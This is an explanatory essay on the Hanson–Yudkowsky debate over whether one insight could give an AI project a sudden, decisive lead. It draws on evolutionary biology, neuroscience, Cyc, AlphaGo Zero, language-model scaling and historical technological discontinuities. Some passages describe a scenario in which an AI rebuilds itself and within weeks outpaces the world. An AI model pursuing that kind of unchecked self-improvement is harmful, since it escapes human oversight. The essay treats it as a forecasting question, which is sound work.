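Once other parts of an organism depend on a gene, changing that gene becomes risky. Wimsatt and Schank (2004), in *Generative Entrenchment, Modularity and Evolvability*, model development as a network with arrows from each part or event to those it affects. A part's *generative entrenchment* is how much of the network lies downstream of it. In the simplest models, the chance that changing a part improves the organism falls exponentially with the number of downstream parts, just as the chance of getting a whole new design right falls with the number of choices in it. Consistent with this, some genes that control human embryonic development still have recognisable counterparts in fruit flies.

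Wimsatt and Schank tested the idea on simulated gene networks. Kauffman had earlier run a simulation in which every correct connection between genes mattered equally. After 1,000 generations, mutation had scrambled about 45 percent of the connections, and he argued that selection could not maintain a specific design in a large network. Wimsatt and Schank made losing a connection more harmful when more of the network lay downstream. About half the connections still decayed, but selection preserved those on which most else depended, and nearly all the lost connections had few consequences.

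The theory predicts that the earliest stages of development should vary least between species, since everything later depends on them, but this prediction often fails. Early development differs considerably among amphibians, sea squirts and sea urchins, and vertebrate embryos start out different, come to resemble one another at a middle stage and then diverge again. Wimsatt and Schank suspect that their models leave out the factors that reduce entrenchment. When a gene duplicates, for example, one copy can change while the other keeps doing the original job. Modularity also reduces entrenchment by limiting how much depends on any one part.

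Entrenchment gives some support to the case for starting over. A gradual process tends to improve the parts that little else depends on and leave the foundations alone, so a very old feature may survive because changing it is dangerous rather than because it is good. Yudkowsky suspects that human thought relies on sensory machinery partly because it already existed, and that an engineer might have built something separate for thought.

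He also warns against being too quick to leave out parts of the brain's design that seem unnecessary. Evidence from people with brain injuries suggests that the area that recognises faces supports fine visual expertise in general. A designer who left it out of an early AI, thinking it useful only for human social life, might therefore lose much more than face recognition. The warning fits Hanson's premise that nobody can predict the joint effect of many changes.

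### Specialised regions or one repeated circuit

A brain can have billions of cells and still have a simple architecture, if most of it repeats one circuit. Discovering that circuit might bring a very large gain at once. If the brain is instead a collection of different devices, anyone trying to match it would probably have to work them out one by one.

Brain imaging shows that many brain regions are specialised. *An efficient multifunction fMRI localizer for high-level visual, auditory, and cognitive regions* (2025) presents a 14-minute scan that finds, in each person, regions that respond selectively to faces, scenes, bodies, objects or written words. Others respond to speech, to language, or to reasoning about what other people think. Almost every neurotypical person has these regions and a more general system that becomes active during many kinds of demanding tasks.

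Tooby and Cosmides argued that the mind, like the body, must consist of many special-purpose organs. As evidence, they cited early AI programs, which could not do even simple things without elaborate built-in procedures. That part of their case has weakened, since neural networks now learn to recognise images and use language through general training. Specialisation in the brain also need not be inherited. Some brain regions specialise in written words, but writing is only about 5,000 years old, too recent for selection to have built a reading organ, so experience must have shaped regions that evolved for something else.

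Most of the evidence for a repeated circuit comes from the *cortex*, the folded outer sheet of the brain. Almost all of the cortex has the same six layers, and *A ubiquitous spectrolaminar motif of local field potential power* (2024) describes a pattern of electrical activity across those layers that recurs throughout the primate cortex. Some neuroscientists have proposed that every area uses variations of one "canonical microcircuit". However, the standard wiring diagram for this circuit comes from the visual cortex of cats, and *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience* (2026) points out that the circuit's proponents assume the wiring repeats in other areas and species.

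Cell counts at first seemed to confirm that the cortex is uniform. Researchers found 80 to 120 neurons in every cylinder of cortex 0.03 millimetres wide, across several areas and species. The main exception was the primary visual cortex of primates, with about 270. According to *The large numbers of minicolumns in the primary visual cortex* (2022), later work has not supported this uniformity. In monkeys, for instance, the input branches of one type of neuron become more elaborate from the primary visual area onwards. *The cortical spectrum* (2022) calls it misleading to describe the cortex as either a patchwork of separate devices or a uniform sheet, because its structure varies gradually and systematically from one area to the next.

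#### Ferrets that saw with their auditory cortex

The most striking evidence for a shared circuit comes from experiments on newborn ferrets, reviewed in *Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023). Researchers rerouted nerve fibres from the eye to the relay station that normally supplies the auditory cortex. As the animals grew, their auditory cortex developed patches of cells that responded to lines at particular angles, and its internal connections came to resemble those of visual cortex. In a later experiment, rewired ferrets could tell lights from sounds while relying mainly on the rerouted pathway. When the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the animals mostly stopped detecting the light but could still detect sounds.

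Makin and Krakauer deny that this shows the cortex can take on any function. Detecting a light does not require cells that respond to angled lines, so the behaviour doesn't prove that the auditory cortex acquired a new visual computation. They prefer the explanation, also offered by the original experimenters, that the primary sensory areas perform similar operations on whatever input they get.

Makin and Krakauer conclude that an inherited plan limits what each brain region can do throughout life. They cite a study of mice in which a small stroke destroyed the patch of cortex devoted to one whisker. When the mice had to rely on that whisker, neighbouring cells that already responded to it began to respond more strongly, but no other cells started responding to it.

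Even on their account, sensory areas have much in common. Overall, the evidence fits a common plan with graded variations, which inputs and experience then specialise. A designer would therefore have more than one thing to get right, but fewer than the number of specialised regions suggests.

Finding that the brain is a patchwork of special devices would not settle the dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky, because they largely agreed that minds have many interacting parts. They disagreed about how much a designer could gain by understanding them. In 2002 Yudkowsky described intelligence as a system of many interdependent parts, and he blamed much of AI's past failure on "physics envy", the search for a single simple principle.

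### Genetic differences between people

Geneticists find that a very large number of genetic variants each have a tiny influence on the human mind. *Unraveling the shared genetics of common epilepsies and general cognitive ability* (2024) estimates that about 11,000 variants affect general cognitive ability. If a small genetic change could greatly improve a human mind, geneticists might hope to find it in someone alive today, but they haven't found one.

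*Imputation of fluid intelligence scores reduces ascertainment bias* (van den Berg, Malawsky and colleagues, 2026), the largest search so far, linked 620 common genetic variants to scores on tests of reasoning and other mental abilities, using data from 490,700 people. Each variant typically shifts the score by less than 0.1 standard deviations, or 1.5 IQ points. Many participants had never taken the test, so the researchers estimated their scores from other information, and these estimates probably reflect some influences other than cognitive ability.

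Van den Berg and colleagues also identified larger effects from rare damaging variants in 26 genes. In all 26, these variants lowered scores by roughly 0.25 to 1 standard deviation.

A well-adjusted system of many parts should show this pattern, with many small adjustments available and most large changes breaking something. But the search for rare variants concentrated on those likely to damage a protein, so it had little chance of finding a large improvement. Comparing people also cannot reveal a mutation that greatly improved the mind with few drawbacks, because it would have spread to everyone long ago. As Tooby and Cosmides point out, genes specify that humans have two legs, yet genetic differences between people explain none of the variation in leg number, because there is virtually no variation.

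*The impact of rare protein coding genetic variation on adult cognitive function* (2023), a study of 485,930 adults, found that the effects of rare and common variants add up. This is only weak evidence against interdependence, where the effect of one variant depends on the others. In almost any smoothly varying system, the effects of sufficiently small changes roughly add up, even when large changes interact strongly.

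Many small genetic effects could in principle add up to a large improvement in a mind. Suppose 10,000 variants had equal effects and each person had an even chance of getting the better version of each. People would average 5,000 better versions, with a standard deviation of 50. Someone with all 10,000 would be 100 standard deviations above the average. Nobody expects the effects to keep adding up that far, but even 10 standard deviations would be further above the average than anyone alive.

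### Humans and chimpanzees

Improvements that all humans share can be seen only by comparing humans with other species. Hanson summarises how Yudkowsky uses this comparison in *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011), written after the two debated in person. Humans have completely dominated their chimpanzee relatives, and no chimpanzee can work as a scientist. Since the two species are so closely related, a modest change in brain design seems to have had enormous consequences, and there may be other equally powerful changes still to be discovered.

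The most obvious difference between human and chimpanzee brains is size. *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* (2015) gives about 86 billion neurons for humans and an estimated 28 billion for chimpanzees. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argues that the human figure could be anywhere from 61 to 99 billion, which would be 2.2 to 3.5 times the chimpanzee estimate.

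In other respects the human brain looks ordinary for a primate. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* (2014) reports that the human brain has the mass expected for its number of neurons and the expected balance between neurons in the cortex and elsewhere. This fits Hanson's understanding that humans and chimpanzees have much the same architecture.

Enlarging a brain may take little genetic change. The cells that give rise to neurons first multiply by dividing in two, so each extra round of division doubles their number, and fewer than two extra rounds would triple it. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* (2020) suggests that small changes in gene regulation, by prolonging growth before birth, may account for much of the increase in brain size in the human line. If so, a few small changes roughly tripled the brain's size without a new design. In a computer, the nearest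 equivalent would be a larger model with more compute, rather than a new architecture.

Size can't be the whole explanation. An African elephant has 257 billion neurons, about three times the human number, but *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports that 97.5 percent of them are in the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement. The elephant's cortex has only about a third as many neurons as a human's. Brains also differ in how their areas are connected. *Connectivity Profile and Function of Uniquely Human Cortical Areas* (2025) identifies areas whose wiring differs most between humans and chimpanzees, and links them to several kinds of behaviour. It is unclear whether such differences amount to the major change in architecture that would count against Hanson.

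#### The reply from culture

Hanson attributes human success to culture, the accumulation of knowledge across generations. Chimpanzees have some culture, but language made human culture more precise and easier to pass on, and free hands and wider ranges gave people more use for that culture. He adds that culture brings only minor benefits until it has enough support, and large ones after that.

A simple model shows how such a threshold could work. Suppose each generation discovers one unit of knowledge and passes on a fixed fraction f of what it knows. The total settles at 1/(1 − f) units, which is 2 if half survives each generation, 10 if 90 percent survives, and 100 if 99 percent survives. Raising the fraction from 90 to 99 percent, a fairly small improvement in teaching or learning, multiplies knowledge tenfold. If knowledge also makes discovery easier, the total may never level off.

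This explains why the effect was so large without supposing that human brains are hugely better at thinking. But a chimpanzee that grows up surrounded by human knowledge does not absorb most of it, so something in the human brain had to change before culture could develop rapidly. The comparison favours Yudkowsky on the narrow question of whether a modest change to a mind can have vast effects.

Culture matters more to the question of speed. If Hanson is right, the gains came over thousands of generations as knowledge built up in whole populations. He notes that whatever first distinguished humans did not immediately let them support a larger population, but only made their capacity to do so grow faster. That is very unlike one brain overtaking the world within weeks. But he also concedes that chimpanzees could neither copy humans nor complement them enough to share in the gains, whereas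 latecomers to farming and industry still benefited greatly.

Hanson's answer to the point about scientists is uneven. He observes that people with low IQ can't do the most demanding jobs either, and that there is no reason to think they lack a special piece of architecture. The genetic evidence fits that well. He says chimpanzees don't do even the simplest jobs because few animal species accept human orders, but this explains disobedience better than it explains a failure to learn language.

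The comparison also does not show how large the individual steps were. The human and chimpanzee lines separated about six million years ago. At 20 to 25 years per generation, that allows at least 240,000 generations, enough time for many small changes to spread one after another. Those changes modified an existing primate brain, so human evolution is not an example of a successful redesign from scratch.

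### Which limits apply to designers

Some of the obstacles seen in evolution are specific to biology. Engineers can copy a good combination of parts intact, keep an unfinished component that isn't useful yet and, as Yudkowsky stresses, plan several changes together.

Evolution can need stepping-stones even without the shuffling of genes. Lenski's digital organisms reproduced asexually and copied their whole programs, yet all 50 populations failed to evolve EQU when nothing simpler earned a reward. A program halfway to EQU earned no more reward than one nowhere near it. A designer with no theory and no way to test partial results faces the same difficulty. Entrenchment also affects designers, since changing one part can break whatever depends on it.

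Biology shows how natural selection, which has no foresight, builds minds. Designers don't have to follow the same path if they can predict the effects of their changes, or measure progress at stages that would have given an organism no reproductive advantage.

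## Whether a designer can make the leaps that evolution cannot

Evolution cannot develop a part in advance for another part that will need it later. Engineers can, and in 2002 Yudkowsky argued that this lets them build minds in ways that natural selection cannot. He still thought minds were complex, and he compared the subsystems of intelligence to the organs of a body, where removing the heart stops the whole body instead of making the person slightly less efficient.

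Hanson could accept that description. The two argued for years over how much a designer can work out in advance and how much difference a single good idea about thinking might make.

### What foresight can do

Yudkowsky writes that a human planner can "jump sharp fitness gradients by executing multiple simultaneous actions". Even when each change alone would make a system worse, a designer can make several matching changes together and reach a better design, as in the move from 000 to 111 in the earlier three-part example.

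He also expected AI to develop in a different order from humans. Human ancestors had very complex brains long before they had general intelligence, because each part first had to be useful for something else. An AI project could begin with a full set of crude parts that already fit together, "a complete but imbecilic mind", and then refine them, so even starting over would leave most of the work to later improvement.

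How far a designer can leap depends on how reliably they choose the right changes. A designer who gets each change right 80 percent of the time has about a 1 in 3 chance of getting five linked changes all right, so a few attempts should be enough. Modest foresight therefore makes short leaps practical. A redesign with 100 linked changes is still hopeless, for the reason given earlier, unless the designer can test parts of it separately.

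Hanson's favourite example of foresight was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In the 2008 posts that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, Hanson recalls that Engelbart proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build still better tools. In 1968 Engelbart showed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals, but by the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and his team had dispersed. Hanson doubts that a visit to the future to see modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because useful tools also need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users.

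Yudkowsky's explanation was that Engelbart's tools did too little to speed up the work of improving them. One failed project isn't enough evidence to choose between these accounts, but it does show that someone can be right about the general plan decades early and still lack the details needed to make it work.

### Architecture, content and Cyc

Hanson and Yudkowsky drew the line between architecture and content in different places. For Hanson, architecture meant insights into thinking in general, and content covered nearly everything else. In one 2008 post he counted the innovations that evolution had built into human minds as content. Yudkowsky treated this inherited machinery as architecture, since it determines what a brain can learn. They would therefore classify an inborn circuit for recognising faces differently, so part of their disagreement was about words. The rest was about whether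 a small team could find a few general insights worth more than all the detail everyone else had accumulated.

Both admired Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980. It applied rules of thumb and could rewrite them. It made some striking discoveries, but then its progress stalled. Yudkowsky thought it lacked the abstract understanding that lets people search efficiently. Lenat decided it knew too little, and in 1984 he began Cyc to supply the missing knowledge.

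Cyc's staff enter facts as formal statements, such as one linking a person to an occupation, and a program draws conclusions from them through long chains of logic. Ramanathan Guha and Lenat wrote in 1993 that content was the bottleneck for AI and that the software around it was scaffolding.

Yudkowsky proposed testing systems of this kind by replacing every English name inside the program with a meaningless symbol and seeing what it can still do. A chess program plays exactly as well as before. He thought Cyc would turn out to contain knowledge of a few small mathematical objects and none of the real world.

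Language models complicate his diagnosis. They too receive only arbitrary numbers that stand for pieces of words, yet they learn a great deal from how those numbers occur together. Cyc may therefore have been limited more by how few connections people could enter by hand than by containing only symbols. Its owner has said the database contains about 25 million statements, while OpenAI trained its 2020 language model GPT-3 on roughly 300 billion pieces of words.

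At a 2011 debate at the trading firm Jane Street, Yudkowsky said that every year without success counted a little more against Cyc. Hanson answered that nobody had ever known how much knowledge would be enough. That defence could excuse any amount of failure. But Hanson had also made a firmer prediction in 2008, that AIs able to use Cyc's database would be feasible well before AIs able to use ordinary human writing, and the AIs that could use ordinary writing came first.

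### The arguments of 2011

In *Debating Yudkowsky*, written after the debate, Hanson described the scenario he and Yudkowsky disagreed about. A team discovers a powerful insight into the architecture of thinking and builds an AI around it. The AI then looks for more such insights faster than all other teams combined, rebuilds itself to use each one, and within weeks knows more than the rest of the world. Hanson left out the general advantages of software over brains, such as being easy to modify, because every competing team would have them too.

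Yudkowsky offered six reasons to think that very powerful insights remain undiscovered. Two concern the gap between humans and chimpanzees, discussed in the previous section. Another is that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, as though a common factor lay behind them all.

Hanson replied that such a pattern can arise without any special architecture, and in 2014 he added that it would appear even if the brain's modules varied independently. A small calculation supports him. Suppose a brain has 100 modules whose quality varies independently from person to person, and each task uses a random 50 of them. Two tasks then share 25 modules on average, so their scores correlate at about 0.5. People's results would show a common factor even though there was no master component for a designer to find and improve.

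Yudkowsky also pointed to the many systematic errors in human reasoning. During the debate he called the human brain "a completely crap design", citing a simple four-card logic puzzle that most people get wrong. Hanson said that any mind must give up some accuracy to save time and resources, and that it is unclear how much these errors harm people's real decisions. Neither point settles much about the role of insights. These flaws show that better minds are possible, but each might need its own repair.

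Yudkowsky next cited the invention of science, since one new way of thinking allowed progress in many fields. Hanson attributed it to growth in the number of people and the communication between them, with no change to anyone's brain. Finally, Yudkowsky observed that researchers trying to build general AI concentrate on architecture and share little content. Hanson replied that they were a small community, that most AI researchers collect small insights, and that universities discourage the big team projects needed to combine a lot of content.

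Yudkowsky's better argument was what he called the "one wrong number" curve. Someone who dials 90 percent of his phone number correctly still does not reach him. If a mind works only when many parts are right, this interdependence could make progress *more* sudden, because the last correction turns a useless system into a useful one. Hanson granted the general pattern but doubted that it described the difference between humans and chimpanzees.

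Hanson gave five reasons of his own for thinking powerful architectural insights rare.

1. Research on innovation finds that most value comes from many small improvements, and that ideas of very wide scope are rarer and need many small ones to support them.
2. Whatever first distinguished humans, like farming and industry later, raised the growth rate instead of bringing an immediate jump in capacity.
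3. Experienced AI researchers say that new architectures are almost always rearrangements of old ones.
4. Lenat had concluded from Eurisko that the main obstacle was a lack of content.
5. Most AI successes arrive when hardware becomes cheap enough to run old methods on a larger scale.

The third reason is weaker than it looks, because a rearrangement can still be very valuable. The Transformer, for example, combined attention, residual connections and layer normalisation, all of which researchers had already published. The fourth reason became much less convincing when Cyc failed. The first is a sensible starting estimate, but it assumes that intelligence resembles other technologies, which Yudkowsky denied.

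By 2016 Hanson's list had grown to fifteen arguments, which he gave in a single paragraph of his book *The Age of Em*. Muehlhauser (2016) reproduced the paragraph in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. In one of the arguments, Hanson says that architecture matters less than "a mass of capable detail" in brains, as it does in ecosystems, bacteria, cities and economies. A reader complained that the works Hanson cites make a much weaker case than his confident wording suggests, and Muehlhauser agreed.

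### Thousands of modules

Hanson put the argument most clearly in his 2014 review of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. To Hanson, "intelligence" is only a name for being good at mental tasks on average, so there is no single place to improve it. Broad ability probably requires thousands of good modules. To innovate much better than the rest of the world, a system would need much better versions of thousands of modules, and he could not see how one small project could produce them.

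Hanson compared the idea of a lone team inventing superintelligence to what someone in the year 1000 might imagine after hearing that "industry" was coming and that it involved iron and coal. They might picture a blacksmith forging an industry and waving it about in the town square. Hanson also said that in his nine years as an AI researcher, he never saw one reasonable architecture do hugely better than another.

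If a system's ability is the mean of its scores on 1,000 unrelated tasks, a tenfold improvement on one task raises the mean by less than 1 percent. Hanson used the same reasoning to compare general AI to a nation. A nation's economy grows steadily, even when individual firms have sudden successes, because it is the sum of the work of very many firms.

The calculation depends on the tasks being unrelated, but a better way of learning could improve all 1,000 scores at once. Hanson anticipated this objection and replied that a project would have to become much better at hundreds of specific kinds of learning. He later told AI Impacts that most of the value in tools lies in the more specific ones and that intelligence should be no different. The two sides disagree about how many kinds of learning there are, which experiments can check.

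AlphaGo Zero, the self-taught Go program from Google's DeepMind, looked like an early answer to whether a designer can make such leaps. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) stressed how its designers had simplified it. The previous AlphaGo used one network to suggest moves and another to judge positions, and it was first trained on human games. The new version had a single network and reached a superhuman level after three days of playing against itself. Yudkowsky admitted that he had lost money betting against the speed of AlphaGo's progress, because reality was more extreme than his own views.

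Hanson responded that simple tools had beaten people at narrow tasks for decades. Computers sort lists and fit straight lines to data far better than any human. AlphaGo Zero was one more such tool, and he saw no sign that it was close to the last one needed. Software engineers already had many powerful general tools but still solved most problems by combining them in complicated ways.

Go was a favourable case, since its rules are known exactly and a program can generate as many practice games as it needs. When DeepMind moved on to StarCraft II, a video game in which players cannot see everything, its engineers again started from recordings of human play.

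One reader of the exchange said stronger evidence would be a long run of AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex. Language models supplied some of this evidence, since GPT-3 had over 100 times as many parameters as GPT-2, its 2019 predecessor, but almost the same architecture. Daniel Kokotajlo returned to Yudkowsky's post some years later and commented that much of it applied equally to these two models, which used a plain Transformer and a lot of compute to outperform many specialised programs.

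### A simple core that nobody has found yet

In 2025, Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, revived the case for a sudden leap. He believes that intelligence has a "simple(ish) core" which language models lack and which researchers will eventually discover. His evidence is the human cortex, which he regards as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts out random and has about 100 million repeating units. Humans went on to invent farming, science and rockets without any change to their brain design. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* had earlier set out a similar hypothesis, opposing the idea that the brain is made of evolved special-purpose modules.

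Byrnes thinks a mind of human level and speed could learn everything from scratch on about one gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the compute that OpenAI used to train GPT-4. He also thinks that once the new kind of AI does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at essentially everything, will take only 0 to 30 more person-years of research. He estimates that the forecast scenario *AI 2027* puts the same gap at millions of person-years.

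He claims that most of the work comes before a system impresses anyone, not that the discovery will be easy. Language models imitate human text, which quickly gives them useful abilities but, in his view, also limits how capable they can become. A brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, as AlphaGo Zero did. He argues that anything that stopped it from reaching superintelligence would also have stopped it from doing impressive work. He challenges his opponents to name an obstacle that would hold such a system at an intermediate level for years.

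The biological evidence only partly supports him. The cortex seems to follow a common plan with graded variations, which is less uniform than he suggests. He also argues that the brain's design must be simple enough to fit in the genome, which has about 25,000 genes. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes of information, and the brain has around a hundred trillion connections, or more than 16,000 for every bit. Genes cannot specify each connection, so growth and learning must fill in most of the detail. But 750 megabytes is still far more than engineers need to write down the architecture of a language model.

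The strongest of several objections from readers was that a simple core can still take a long time to develop. The reader who raised it guessed that a 30-page guide could convey the core of modern language models, which still took many years to develop. He also named an obstacle of the kind Byrnes had asked for. Early versions of the new AI might need 1,000 times as much compute as the brain, and closing that gap could take years. Meanwhile, people would use the inefficient versions, probably in combination with language models, so the change would be less abrupt.

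The same reader questioned the comparison with Go. He estimated that a program like AlphaGo Zero needs about 30 to 300 times more compute to get from skilled amateur to far beyond the best human. That gap is small by the standards of AI, but not negligible.

Another objection was that natural selection keeps only changes that help, so evolution probably built the brain's algorithm from separate innovations, perhaps 20, each useful without the later ones. Engineers who rediscovered them one by one should then see gradual gains. Someone replied that inventors developed the steam engine through a series of cruder machines that all worked, but a person who copies a modern engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. The reader who had raised the objection conceded that one of the 20 innovations might also provide most of the value.

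Judging by that exchange, Byrnes's scenario is possible but not probable. It requires engineers to find the pieces in an unlucky order, or one piece to matter far more than the rest. The early versions must also be useless, not just inefficient.

Byrnes also assumes that language models will remain ordinary research aids, like search engines. The more of the research they do, the more likely they are to help find the simple core, which would then arrive in a world that already has very capable AI. Byrnes is not sure that this would matter, because he is worried about the period after the discovery.

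### How the predictions fared

In 2023 several people reviewed the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky and disagreed about who had been right. One detailed tally put Hanson slightly ahead. Other readers thought Yudkowsky's mistakes were easier to fix.

Hanson was wrong about Cyc. No leading AI system relies on hand-entered facts, and networks trained on raw text contain far more knowledge than Cyc does. But he was right that a capable AI would need an enormous amount of human knowledge. Developers put great effort into choosing their models' training data. Google's report on PaLM 2, a 2023 language model, lists 18 people for work on data, more than it lists for architecture.

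Yudkowsky was much further off about compute. In 2008 he guessed that an ordinary desktop of that year, or perhaps one from 1996, could run a mind of roughly human ability. He expected better algorithms to matter far more than bigger machines. From 2012 to 2020, the compute used in leading training runs doubled about every six months, a roughly 65,000-fold increase, and most of the famous results depended on that growth. Hanson's fifth reason, that successes come when hardware gets cheap enough for old methods, describes those years well.

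Yudkowsky estimated what the best possible design would need, and nobody has found that design. One reader argued that researchers in 2008 would have gained more from the paper that introduced the Transformer than from a shipment of modern chips. The controlled experiments in a later section measure how much the Transformer contributed.

Yudkowsky also misjudged how much AI projects would learn from each other. At the 2011 debate he likened them to species that exchange no genes, since each team wrote its own code and used little of what other teams had learned. Hanson expected designs to converge as the technology matured, the way car designs had. Today most leading laboratories use variants of one architecture, and a published improvement to it can help programs that handle text, images or speech. That makes it harder for a single team to get far ahead.

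In 2021 Yudkowsky said that reality had turned out to be even further from Hanson's position than his own position was. He was unpleasantly surprised that such simple architectures could produce broadly capable AI, and that adding compute improved it so quickly.

The surprise counts against Yudkowsky's earlier work as well as Hanson's. In the 2002 paper, Yudkowsky classed neural networks as tools that researchers can apply to almost any problem but that do not add up to a mind, and wrote that "genericity is not the same as generality". He also called intelligence without senses a bad approach, partly because AI's pioneers had tried it and failed, but GPT-3 learned from text alone. His prediction that a few insights would achieve a lot was more accurate than his account of what a mind must contain.

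### A short recipe with an intricate result

A few hundred lines of code are enough to define a Transformer and its training procedure, but GPT-3's 175 billion parameters take up about 350 gigabytes. Whether such a system is simple depends on whether one looks at the code or the parameters.

A short chess program can start from every possible checkmate with only a few pieces on the board, work backwards, and record the best move in every position that leads there. The resulting table gives perfect play in those positions but takes up a huge amount of storage, and nobody has found a handful of principles that could replace it. Trained networks may be similarly hard to reduce to principles. One commenter suggested that much of a Go program's skill could amount to weighing 20,000 features of the board against each other, and that the right weights are facts about Go that no theory could state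 more briefly.

In 2011 Hanson cited the AI researcher Peter Norvig, who was arguing against the linguist Noam Chomsky that language has no simple, elegant theory and consists largely of messy detail. Language models are consistent with this view, since they became fluent by absorbing the detail without their designers having to write it down. Hanson can therefore say that a capable mind contains a vast number of particular skills, and Yudkowsky can say that a small general design was enough to acquire them.

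The recipe also has many details. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 through many small changes. A reader of the 2023 tally replied that the first system to reach a new level is usually full of clumsy fixes, and bet that someone would match GPT-4 within two or three years using very simple code and at most two new ideas.

The important change since 2014 for the question of a sudden lead is that developers no longer have to improve thousands of modules separately. A better training method can improve most of a model's skills at once, and Hanson's argument from averages does not rule that out. But a method that fits in a few hundred lines of code is easy for rivals to copy once it is leaked or published. A team that kept it secret would still have to pay for the data and compute needed to produce a working mind with it.

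## Cities, technologies and software that were rebuilt from scratch

Governments have built whole cities from a single plan on empty land, so we can check part of Hanson's comparison against real cases. Engineers have also replaced entire technologies and rewritten large programs, and left better records of what each new version gained and lost.

### Brasília and Songdo

Brasília, the capital of Brazil since 1960, is one of the most thorough attempts to design a city all at once. The planner Lúcio Costa won the design competition in 1957 with a short text and freehand sketches, and no population or economic studies. He and the architect Oscar Niemeyer wanted to get rid of traditional streets and street corners. They also wanted officials of different ranks to live side by side in similar apartment blocks surrounded by parkland.

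The government moved in on schedule, but residents soon began to change the design. The anthropologist James Holston describes one such change in *The Modernist City* (1989). The planners had designed the local shops to face the gardens between the apartment blocks, with a service road behind them. Shopkeepers and customers preferred the road side, so the back entrances became the shop fronts and the service roads became shopping streets.

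A larger omission was the people who built the city. The planners expected the construction workers to leave when the work ended, but they stayed, and the government had to found the first satellite town for them in 1958, two years before the capital opened. By 1980, according to James Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998), three quarters of the population lived in settlements that the plan had not anticipated, while the planned city held less than half of the 557,000 people projected for it. The urban planner Alain Bertaud has shown that Brasília, unlike most cities, becomes denser with distance from the centre, which makes ordinary journeys long.

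Songdo, in South Korea, is a more recent case, begun in the early 2000s on land reclaimed from the sea at Incheon. The developers planned a district for multinational companies, with sensors throughout and pneumatic pipes to carry away household rubbish, at a projected cost of about $40 billion. In 2018 it had little more than 100,000 residents, about a third of the number planned for 2020, and few foreign companies had come. The population has since roughly doubled, but Songdo grew mostly as a place of apartments, universities and drug factories rather than as the planned business hub.

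Both cities work, though Hanson's fourth premise would suggest otherwise if a total redesign consisted mostly of mistakes. One reason is that the planners replaced the layout but kept the apartment block, the sewer, the company and the legal system, which people had already refined elsewhere. Most of the mistakes were in the new parts, and residents and officials corrected them one at a time.

Neither city became so much better than its rivals that people abandoned Seoul or São Paulo for it, which is all Hanson's argument requires. But the evidence is limited. Brasília is one of the richest places in Brazil largely because the government pays good salaries there, so its wealth is little evidence of how good the plan was. Nobody knows what the same money would have achieved in existing cities. Some planned towns did about what their planners hoped. The British government designated Milton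 Keynes in 1967 for about 250,000 people, and more than that now live there. Its planners deliberately left much of the detail for later.

### A century of progress in one step

There is more evidence about technology. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for cases where a technology suddenly leapt ahead of its past trend. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the group collected about ninety suggestions by asking people online, offering a bounty and searching for graphs with abrupt bends, then kept those for which it could find data. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last revised substantially in 2020) reports on 38 trends in 21 areas.

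The researchers measured each jump in years of ordinary progress. Suppose a technology scored 600 units five years ago and had been gaining 2 units a year, and a new version scores 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only five, so the jump is 95 years. They called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if a researcher judged that it clearly broke from a well-established trend.

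*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports 88 cases where technology jumped ahead by at least ten years of progress at once, 39 of them large. Many of these jumps came from short or erratic trends, where a surprising data point is weak evidence of a real change. Only ten events produced a jump that was both large and robust. The paper discusses each of them and suggests causes for most.

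| Event | What jumped | Years of progress | Likely source of the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 | Building in stone on a colossal scale |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 | One engineer's decision to build a giant |
| First Atlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | Cable in place of ships |
| Second Atlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | The same, after the first cable failed |
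| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | A military wish for extreme range |
| First non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 (military loads) | Aircraft range reached the width of the ocean |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | Over 100 | A new theory of bridge design |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per weight | About 7,000 | New physics and huge spending |
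| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of military loads | About 500 | Rocket range reached the width of the ocean |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 | An unexpected class of materials |

In five of the ten cases, one kind of machine took over from another: cables from ships (twice), aircraft from ships, missiles from aircraft, and nuclear bombs from chemical ones. In most of these, the new machine had been improving gradually elsewhere, even though the change looks like a victory for a new design. Telegraphs already ran on land. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane flew at about 30 miles per hour, roughly the speed of the fastest liner in 1909, but it could not cross an ocean. Aircraft then became faster and flew further each year, but they did not affect the Atlantic record until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. That aircraft was a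 modified bomber, and it crossed about four times as fast as the best liner.

The missile is a purer example of the same effect. It coasts for most of its flight, so it can only cross the Atlantic if it starts at thousands of miles an hour. Grace notes that anyone following rocket speeds could have predicted the jump. A small improvement in a design can cause a large jump in a record if the design has to pass some threshold before it counts. The same might happen with a mind that becomes useful for a job only once it makes few enough errors.

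Nuclear weapons are better evidence for Yudkowsky's view. Conventional explosives had improved about fourfold in a thousand years, and the first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT. Physicists knew from theory that this was possible before anyone built a bomb, so Premise 3 of Hanson's argument, that no theory predicts the joint effect of many changes, was largely false in this case. But the project cost about $23 billion in 2018 prices, and the bombs were not clearly a cheaper way to produce an explosion.

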